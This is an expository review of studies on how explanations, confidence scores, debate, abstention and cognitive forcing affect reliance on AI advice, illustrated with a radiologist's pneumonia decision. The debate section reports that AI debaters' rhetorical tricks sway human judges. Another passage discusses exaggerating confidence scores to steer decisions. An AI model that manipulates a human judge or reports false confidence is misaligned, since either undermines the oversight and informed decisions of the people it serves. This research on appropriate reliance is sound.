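Ordinary SHAP made almost no difference. The highlights improved estimates by about one point when the AI had more to add, but worsened them by about the same amount when it had less to add. A designer should therefore estimate how much the AI adds before using the highlights. The significance tests treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, which makes both effects look more certain than they are.

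Sessions took 22 to 23 minutes with or without the highlights, and the difference was not significant. People gave prices instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, so the experiment could not measure a rate of underreliance.

### Evidence for every option and no recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his framework, *evaluative AI*, the software does not necessarily recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options, and the person then chooses which of the remaining ones to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. The radiologist might open two panels:

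> The edge of the diaphragm is blurred beside the shadow, which supports pneumonia, but the rest of the lung is clear, which counts against it. Posture is the other possible explanation, because the patient is leaning and the lungs are not fully expanded, but the blurred edge of the diaphragm counts against it.

Miller argues that a recommendation fixes attention on one answer, while good decision makers compare several. Bansal and colleagues also gave both sides by explaining the top two answers, but they included a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies Miller's approach in a tool for skin cancer images that gives evidence for and against each diagnosis. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a simpler clinical version, in which a graph flagged high-risk segments of a recording and clinicians rewatched them to form their own view.

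One way to calculate the evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used in the first controlled test of the idea. For a finding *x* and a diagnosis *h*, it is

log [probability of *x* if *h* is true ÷ probability of *x* if *h* is false].

If a blurred diaphragm appears in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, its weight for pneumonia is log 4, or about 1.4. A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights is valid only if the findings are independent, so counting two signs produced by the same shadow would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

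Le and colleagues asked 302 people to say whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Recommendation with the evidence for it | Evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | Evidence for and against all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
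| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People shown a recommendation agreed with the AI only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For people shown evidence on every option, the difference was 22 points. They were better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and also less inclined to follow it.

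However, underreliance rose from 18% to 24%. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the AI is wrong half the time, but not when it is very accurate. If these rates stayed the same, people would avoid more wrong answers than they lost right ones only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would avoid about two wrong answers per 100 cases and lose about six right ones.

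Showing all the evidence also fails when the evidence is misleading. For one house, every piece of evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for and against. Lower error scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

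| | Average error score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' error scores did not differ significantly, and they are imprecise because each person made only four judgments. But the evaluative group did worst on average, so there is no evidence here that the design helped. When there are only two possible answers, evidence against one is also evidence for the other, so people have less to gain from seeing both sides. Le and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had three options and saw all the evidence without having to ask for it.

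A common objection to evaluative AI is that it gives the person more work. In Kornowicz's study, people using evaluative AI took about ten seconds longer per case than those who saw only a recommendation, but slightly less time than those who saw a recommendation with evidence. Most of the extra time seems to be spent reading evidence, which would explain why Le and colleagues, who gave every group some evidence, found no difference in time. Participants did not report a higher mental workload. However, only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence in every case, so many people avoided extra work by skipping evidence.

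### Arguing against the AI when trust is high

Some people need a reason to take the AI more seriously, and others need a reason to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a display that changes with the person's trust. For each of 30 questions in their experiments, people answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

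Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. When the doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

If a radiologist's last rating was below 5, the display would add a supporting explanation, like the ordinary one about the shadow but a few sentences long. If it was above 8, she would see a *counter-explanation*, which gives reasons why the recommendation might be wrong:

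> Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, but the lungs are not fully expanded, and that could also produce this shadow.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it targets | Underreliance down 13–31% | Overreliance down 10–23% |
| Underreliance and overreliance added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

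The ranges cover three experiments, and the figures count only disagreements that arose at that level of trust. Neither explanation reduced one type of error while increasing the other by as much. Across all disagreements, people decided best when a single session used both explanations. Showing the same explanations in every case was less effective, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

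These effects are large for this field, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. The comparison is also less reliable than a fully randomised one, because the explanations could change people's later trust, which determined which of their decisions the researchers counted. When trust was high, a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down.

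Hospitals would find this design hard to copy. Radiologists often don't learn the true diagnosis for days, if at all, and few would rate their trust after every X-ray. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not infer it accurately. The design also slows people down, because they had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation.

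### A second AI that disagrees

A counter-explanation comes from the same AI that made the recommendation. A *dissenting explanation* comes from another AI that reached a different answer:

> A second AI reads this X-ray as clear. It attributes the shadow to incomplete expansion of the lungs.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Those who saw an explanation from one model and a dissenting explanation from another accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the first explanation, and fewer than those who saw a single model's arguments for both sides. The source of an objection therefore seems to matter as well as its content. People may reasonably take a real disagreement between two systems as a sign that the case is difficult, whereas a single system can list objections to any answer.

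Accuracy did not change significantly. If people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but were right no more often overall, they must have lost right answers elsewhere, most likely by rejecting correct recommendations. Participants also trusted the AI least in this condition. A hospital would need to run two systems, and the design does not help when both make the same mistake.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

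In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It works only if false claims are harder to defend than to refute. For the X-ray, one AI would argue that the blurred diaphragm points to pneumonia. The other would reply that poorly expanded lungs can blur it too, and the radiologist would decide which argument was more convincing.

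Studies usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

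The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the published percentages, that group had about 92 people and the other about 80, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the final 9-point difference. In a separate group that read debates before discussing them, accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, which was also not significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the two results make a real benefit fairly likely, but about four in ten people still chose the wrong statement after a debate.

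In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19. When a single AI adviser argued against their initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Debate led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser did, and fewer people changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Because a debate gives no recommendation to accept or reject, that change is its nearest equivalent to overreliance, and it has no rate of underreliance.

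A debate only helps if people can recognise the better argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, and only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a trick. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary AI arguments may have less effect.

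Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may not explain this large difference, because there were only four stories and the correct side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. A designer can still easily guard against any effect of order or length by varying which argument comes first and limiting both to the same length.

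The larger drawback of a debate is the time it takes. Carro and colleagues used debates with six turns of up to 100 words each, which would take two to three minutes to read. A radiologist with dozens of X-rays to report could read a full debate for only a few of them.

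## Showing how confident the AI is

A person can read a confidence score in about a second, so it suits a radiologist with dozens of X-rays far better than a debate does. If the score is usually high when the AI is right and low when it is wrong, it could also give her a reason to switch to the AI's answer in some disagreements and keep her own in others, which many explanations fail to do.

Designers usually aim for *calibration*, the match between the AI's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated AI makes 100 recommendations with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. But the person deciding can't tell from the 80% how likely the AI is to be right when the two disagree.

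### How far a score should move someone

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone looks at the case. A person is 70% sure of A, and the AI recommends B with a score of 80%. The AI's odds for B are 80 to 20, or 4. The person's odds for B are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If the two make their errors independently, the odds multiply:

4 × 0.43 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of about 63%, so she should switch to B, though without much certainty.

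If the AI is overconfident and only 65% of the recommendations it scores at 80% are right, its true odds for B are 65 to 35, or 1.86. Multiplying those odds by 0.43 gives 0.80, which puts B at about 44%, so she should keep A.

Under these assumptions, she should switch whenever the AI's true accuracy at that score is higher than her own confidence. If a score of 80% is reliable, someone who is 70% sure should switch but someone who is 90% sure should not, so no single cutoff on the score suits every disagreement.

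Counting cases gives the same answer. Take 100 cases in which a well-calibrated AI shows 80%, and a person who is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is:

| | AI right | AI wrong | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| She disagrees | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| All cases | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A score that is calibrated over all cases overstates the AI's accuracy when a competent person disagrees with it, because her disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong. The 80% would be correct for disagreements only if her own judgment were no better than a coin toss. Berger and colleagues' pooled data show the same gap between the AI's accuracy overall and its accuracy in disagreements.

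The assumption that A and B start out equally likely often fails in medicine. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, the radiologist is 70% sure that this one doesn't, and the AI puts the chance at 80%. Both figures already take the 10% into account, so multiplying them counts it twice. The correction is to divide by the odds that applied before anyone looked, which are 1 to 9:

(4 × 0.43) ÷ (1/9) = 15.4

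That is a 94% chance of pneumonia. A radiologist who puts the chance at 30% when the usual figure is 10% has detected signs of the disease, and so has the AI, even though their verdicts differ.

Independence is also doubtful, since the same shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Most real cases lie between two extremes. If the AI's score already reflects everything the radiologist saw, and more, she should adopt its 80%. If her judgment already properly reflects everything the AI used, its score adds nothing and she should stay at 70% for her own answer.

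The calculation also depends on her own 70% being reliable. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants' confidence ratings correlated moderately with their accuracy (0.48). People use their own confidence when they disagree with an AI. Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

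However, many people are too sure of themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. If the person in the example is right only 60% of the time when she feels 70% sure, the probability of B rises from 63% to 73%. Improving the AI's score would not correct her overconfidence.

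### Better-placed trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed 72 online workers eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more in two steps, and learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right.

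Half of the workers saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar individuals. The researchers also varied whether the workers saw the AI's prediction before choosing whether to use it, and whether they were given marital status, a useful fact that the AI lacked. Neither made a significant difference to how often people relied on the AI.

The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave them more uncertain cases than a random sample would have, and brought the AI's accuracy down to 75%. The workers alone were right 65% of the time.

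Without scores, people chose the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, but the scores made little difference when its confidence was lower. So people understood the scores and adjusted their trust in the right direction, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

The researchers attribute this to overlap between the cases that were hard for the AI and those that were hard for people. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few chances to switch to its answer. When its confidence was low, people were even less accurate than the AI, so keeping their own answers did not help. People can tell from a low score that the AI may be wrong, but they also need information the AI lacks to correct it.

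Only 36 people saw scores, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In a companion experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They switched about equally often at every level of AI confidence, as did people who saw neither a chart nor a score, but nine people are too few to rule out an effect.

Later studies do not settle whether confidence scores improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues showed a score to everyone who saw a recommendation, so their study cannot isolate the score's effect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways to present an AI's uncertainty about skin-cancer images. People were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was more accurate still on its own. Average accuracy on an image rose if the AI was right about it and fell if the AI was wrong, so people still followed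 the AI's errors when shown its uncertainty.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had checked that their AI was well calibrated. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI is poorly calibrated. In the study, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three options, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score differed between groups.

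| Average score | People adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed that scores were too high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | n/a |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Confidence scores that were too high increased overreliance, and scores that were too low increased underreliance. Either error removed around 40% of the benefit people got from the AI. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right.

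In a second experiment with another 126 participants, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its performance. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, and overreliance on the overconfident AI fell. But people also trusted the AI's predictions less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its right answers. The warning did not significantly improve people's results with the AI. Participants seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence scores as a sign that the AI itself was bad, though they could in principle have subtracted ten points from every score.

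People can learn to correct a confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence, and asked whether the guess was right. The dots were evenly split between colours, so only the confidence score could help people judge the guess. The AI was right half the time, and people saw the result after each of 50 trials.

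| | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 62% | 86% |
| Scores too high | 55% | 87% |
| Scores too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher scores when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the AI's score and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

log[*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)].

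Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to changes in the score. After each trial, the person adjusts both according to how wrong the last estimate was. Someone who learns that the scores are too high lowers *b*. The fitted model suggests that people initially overtrusted the AI, thinking it about 65% likely to be right when it showed a confidence score of 50%.

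When the scores were reversed, *w* had to become negative. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern well enough to pass 60% accuracy late in the session, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. People expect a higher score to mean a more reliable answer, and many cannot give up that expectation even when every trial contradicts it.

The conditions for learning were unusually good. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that a perfect observer would have reached 97% accuracy. People had no answer of their own to defend, and they found out immediately whether they were right. A radiologist may wait days to learn the diagnosis, so a hospital cannot count on its staff to learn from experience how to adjust for a miscalibrated display.

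### When a calibrated score is still misleading

It is reasonable to expect higher confidence scores to mean more reliable advice. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that in some situations nobody with this expectation can make the best decisions, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

Here is an example with 200 X-rays. An old scar can look to the AI like strong evidence of pneumonia, but the radiologist has read the patient's history and often knows that a shadow is a scar. The table shows how many patients have pneumonia:

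| | AI's score for pneumonia is 60% | AI's score for pneumonia is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist leans towards pneumonia | 30 of 50 (60%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Radiologist leans against it | 30 of 50 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All X-rays | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. But when the radiologist leans against pneumonia, she should accept the AI's diagnosis at 60% and reject it at 80%, because most of the 80% cases where she leans that way are scars. She would then get 144 out of 200 right. If she never trusts a higher score less than a lower one, she can get at most 140 right, the same as if she followed the AI every time.

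The researchers call the missing property *alignment* with the person's confidence. It requires that if the person and the AI are both at least as confident of pneumonia in one group of cases as in another, pneumonia is at least as common in that group. The table breaks this condition in the row where the radiologist leans against pneumonia. When the condition holds, at least one of the best possible policies trusts higher scores at least as much as lower ones. When it nearly holds, the most that such a policy can lose is proportional to the size of the violation. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, but people may still not find it.

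One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the panel would show 40% instead of 80% when the radiologist leans against pneumonia. Because this score already accounts for her opinion, she should follow it directly when she disagrees with the AI instead of discounting it again. The software needs her confidence level before it can calculate the score, as well as enough past cases at each level. Two radiologists who lean different ways would see different scores for the same X-ray, which a hospital might find hard to explain.

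Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. The AI's scores were almost fully aligned in only one task, recognising cities from photographs. This was also the only task where people with the AI distinguished the two outcomes better than the AI did alone. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many ways.

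Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with an experiment on 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same, perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

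When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Adjusting a score is unlikely to help that much, because the experiment changed people's evidence. In the least aligned group, the biased cards pushed people's errors in the same direction as the AI's, so the AI was less able to correct them. The best result a sensible policy could achieve also barely differed between the groups, so the theorem explains little of the gap.

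The study tested the practical remedy on a fourth group. This group saw the same cards as the least aligned group, but an algorithm had used data from 302 of the participants to recalibrate the AI's scores for different levels of human confidence. The recalibration raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points. There was strong evidence that it helped people keep a good first guess, but only weak evidence that it helped them correct a bad one.

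Some researchers go further and choose scores for their effect on decisions rather than their accuracy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities. According to the trial record for *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, an earlier randomised experiment found that adjusted AI signals could improve loan underwriters' decisions. If people give an AI too little weight, an exaggerated score can compensate. But people who get feedback may learn to correct for the exaggeration, and Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that those who are told about it will trust the AI less. Exaggerating the score also means giving a false number to the person responsible for the decision.

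### Confidence in words

A language model's wording can show confidence, whether or not the screen also displays a score. "This is pneumonia" and "this could be pneumonia" recommend the same diagnosis, but the first sounds more certain. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current models tend to write fluently and confidently by default, and that readers mistake this for reliability. They add that a reliable confidence score is harder to calculate for a language model than for older prediction systems. Methods for calculating one include using the probabilities the model assigns to its words and checking how consistently it answers the same question.

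A confident tone is most misleading when the model has guessed. The value of a model's answers depends heavily on how often it guesses, instead of declining to answer, when it does not know.

Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60% of the other 40 and gets all 24 wrong, 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the other guesses on only 5% and gets both wrong, 3% of its answers are wrong. If their answers are equally fluent, a reader can't tell which model she is using.

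People respond to explicit statements of confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, with a phrase describing the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about a quarter for people in a pilot study.

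People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's advice on puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 2 points on puzzles where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People whose first answer was wrong mostly switched to right advice when the AI was highly confident, but mostly rejected it when the AI was only slightly confident. People also abandoned right answers more often when wrong advice came with high confidence.

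The researchers call the first set of puzzles "calibrated" in a stricter sense than usual. The phrases in that set always correctly indicated whether the AI was right, whereas a calibrated AI with a confidence score of 80% is still wrong one time in five. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to the most such phrases can achieve than to what a well-calibrated AI would deliver.

Fregosi and colleagues note that some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. Using words instead of percentages avoids this problem, but "highly confident" has no fixed meaning either, and people can't use it in the odds calculation without knowing how often the AI is right when it uses the phrase. A designer could print that figure beside the words.

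Hedging can reduce overreliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance when people looked up information. Hedges are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a model hedges every answer, people become more reluctant to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong.

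The AI's confidence also affects people's own confidence. In the data Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed, people's confidence moved with the AI's score whatever they had thought beforehand. Some change is reasonable because the odds calculation requires it, but the AI can make people worse at knowing when they are right. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of AI help for memory and judgment, and confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who had no AI help.

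A confidence score is harder to use well when people see it before forming their own judgment. If a radiologist sees the AI's 80% confidence score before judging how sure she is, her own estimate partly reflects the AI's. If she then combines the two, she counts the AI's evidence twice.

### The AI's record on similar cases

Another option is to show how often the AI has been right on past cases like the current one. For the radiologist, the panel might read:

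> On 20 earlier X-rays with a similar shadow and a leaning patient, the AI's diagnosis was right 11 times.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Showing its performance on similar past cases improved them, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

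The difference makes sense because overall accuracy is the same number in every disagreement, so it can make people more or less willing to switch but can't help them choose when to do so. A local record varies from case to case, and because it comes from actual outcomes, it can reveal a group of cases in which the AI is regularly overconfident. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's message sounded like a local record, but they calculated it from the AI's own probability, so it would have been wrong wherever that probability was wrong.

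Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI better, so a designer who measured only perceived understanding would have missed the benefit. The researchers suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI more through exposure than through explanation.

A local record needs past cases with known outcomes and a sensible definition of "similar". A narrow definition leaves few cases. If the AI was right on 11 of 20 similar X-rays, its true accuracy on such X-rays could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. A broad definition gives a steadier figure, but one closer to the AI's overall accuracy.

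If the hospital uses a two-step workflow, its records also contain the radiologists' first answers. The panel could show how often the AI was right on similar cases *in which a radiologist disagreed with it*. This would give the radiologist the figure she needs without calculating odds, but the figure would be based on even fewer cases.

### Withholding advice when the AI is unsure

An AI can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, which researchers call *abstention*. With two possible answers, this should do little harm. If the AI abstains below 60% confidence, the only people who would have had a good reason to switch are those less than 60% sure of their own answer. With eight possible answers, it may do more harm, because a 40% chance for one of them can still be useful.

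Abstaining may also change how people respond to the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in a personal finance experiment with 455 participants after exclusions. Each person made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card, in a two-step workflow. Each decision offered four or five options, two of which were equally good. One group received advice every time. The other group learned in advance that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the eight decisions they saw only "No advice available."

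On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the person's own choice. The table shows how often people switched to it:

| | Advice every time | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill in the top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses to abstention differed significantly, but the fall for everyone else was not statistically significant on its own. "Expert" here means someone who feels expert. Participants' actual accuracy on their first answers did not predict how they responded to abstention.

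Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later if the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% if it sometimes abstained. The researchers think that weighing advice tires people who trust their own judgment, and that occasional silence gives them a rest. The self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental effort with abstention, but in the statistical model this explains only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point effect on acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

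The design of the comparison may partly explain this. Where one group saw no advice, the other saw a recommendation to choose the second good option, even if they had already chosen a good one, so the advice was often pointless. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

The AI also abstained at random, and its advice was always sound. This isolates the effect of abstention on people's willingness to accept advice, but nobody could overrely on the AI. If the AI made errors and still abstained at random, self-rated experts who became more willing to switch would presumably accept more wrong recommendations too. Abstention should work better when the AI withholds the advice most likely to be wrong, which again requires reliable confidence scores.

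Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky arrived at almost the opposite policy for fact-checking. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, so asking them to review those cases added little. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a similar policy would have helped with visual puzzles. Letting the AI decide the puzzles it was most confident about would have produced a score of 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for participants who saw the AI's probabilities and made every decision themselves.

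Where the law requires a person to decide every case, the AI cannot decide even those where its confidence is high. The designer can still show uncertain predictions with their low confidence scores, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's policy recommends, because people who know how uncertain a prediction is can use the little evidence it provides.

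## Cognitive forcing functions that make people think before accepting advice

A low confidence score indicates that a recommendation may be wrong, but it only helps a radiologist if she stops to consider it. A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think when deciding. The software might hide its recommendation for 30 seconds while she studies the X-ray, or ask her a question before it lets her accept "pneumonia".

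### From medical checklists to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from doctors who know enough to get the answer right but settle on a wrong one too soon. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes two remedies. Medical schools can teach doctors about common biases and hope they remember the lesson later. Hospitals can instead build a step into the decision itself, such as a checklist, a *diagnostic time-out* (a pause to reconsider the diagnosis) or a requirement to rule out an alternative. These steps are called cognitive forcing functions, and the medical studies cited in the paper found them more effective than teaching.

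The usual theory behind cognitive forcing functions divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, so people use it sparingly. System 1 often works well, and much of an experienced radiologist's skill consists of recognising patterns at a glance. A forcing function is meant to make people use System 2 when they would otherwise have decided with System 1 alone.

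Applied to AI advice, the theory suggests that people rarely weigh each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of how good it is. This would explain why explanations so often raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. The theory is hard to test, though, because most researchers record only people's answers, and they can credit System 2 with almost any improvement that follows an interruption.

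Cognitive forcing does not always work, even in medicine. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave doctors and medical students ten written cases designed to mislead them. No AI was involved. After each case, half of the participants had to use a checklist called SLOW to consider whether they were sure, what information was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants who used the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not.

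Only 76 people gave usable answers, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for. Even so, the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about half a case in ten. People with the checklist averaged 1,472 seconds and the others 1,359, but the difference was not significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether participants had clicked through the checklist without using it. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate.

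### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions with AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove, and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and recommended replacing something else, say the carrots. A person who looked carefully at the plate could catch the error.

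Two simple designs showed the recommendation immediately, with an explanation listing how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs used the same explanation but changed when people saw it:

- With *advice on request*, people had to press a button to see the recommendation.
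- With the *wait*, they saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds first.
- With *answering first*, they used a two-step workflow.

Participants completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different randomly chosen design in each block. Some blocks had no AI, and in the others the AI was wrong on three meals.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it recommended | n/a | 64% | 48% |
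| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When people received wrong advice with a simple explanation, their accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove fell from 49% to 8%. Cognitive forcing raised it to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Forcing had a smaller effect on the complete decision. When the AI was wrong, people given forcing functions got both choices right 9% of the time, compared with 3% for people given simple explanations, and the two groups followed the AI's complete answer about equally often.

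Forcing raised accuracy across all the meals by only 1 point, although the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong should have raised it by almost 5. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and about 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have made people reject some correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. When people had to press a button to see the advice, those who never pressed it would also have missed the AI's correct answers.

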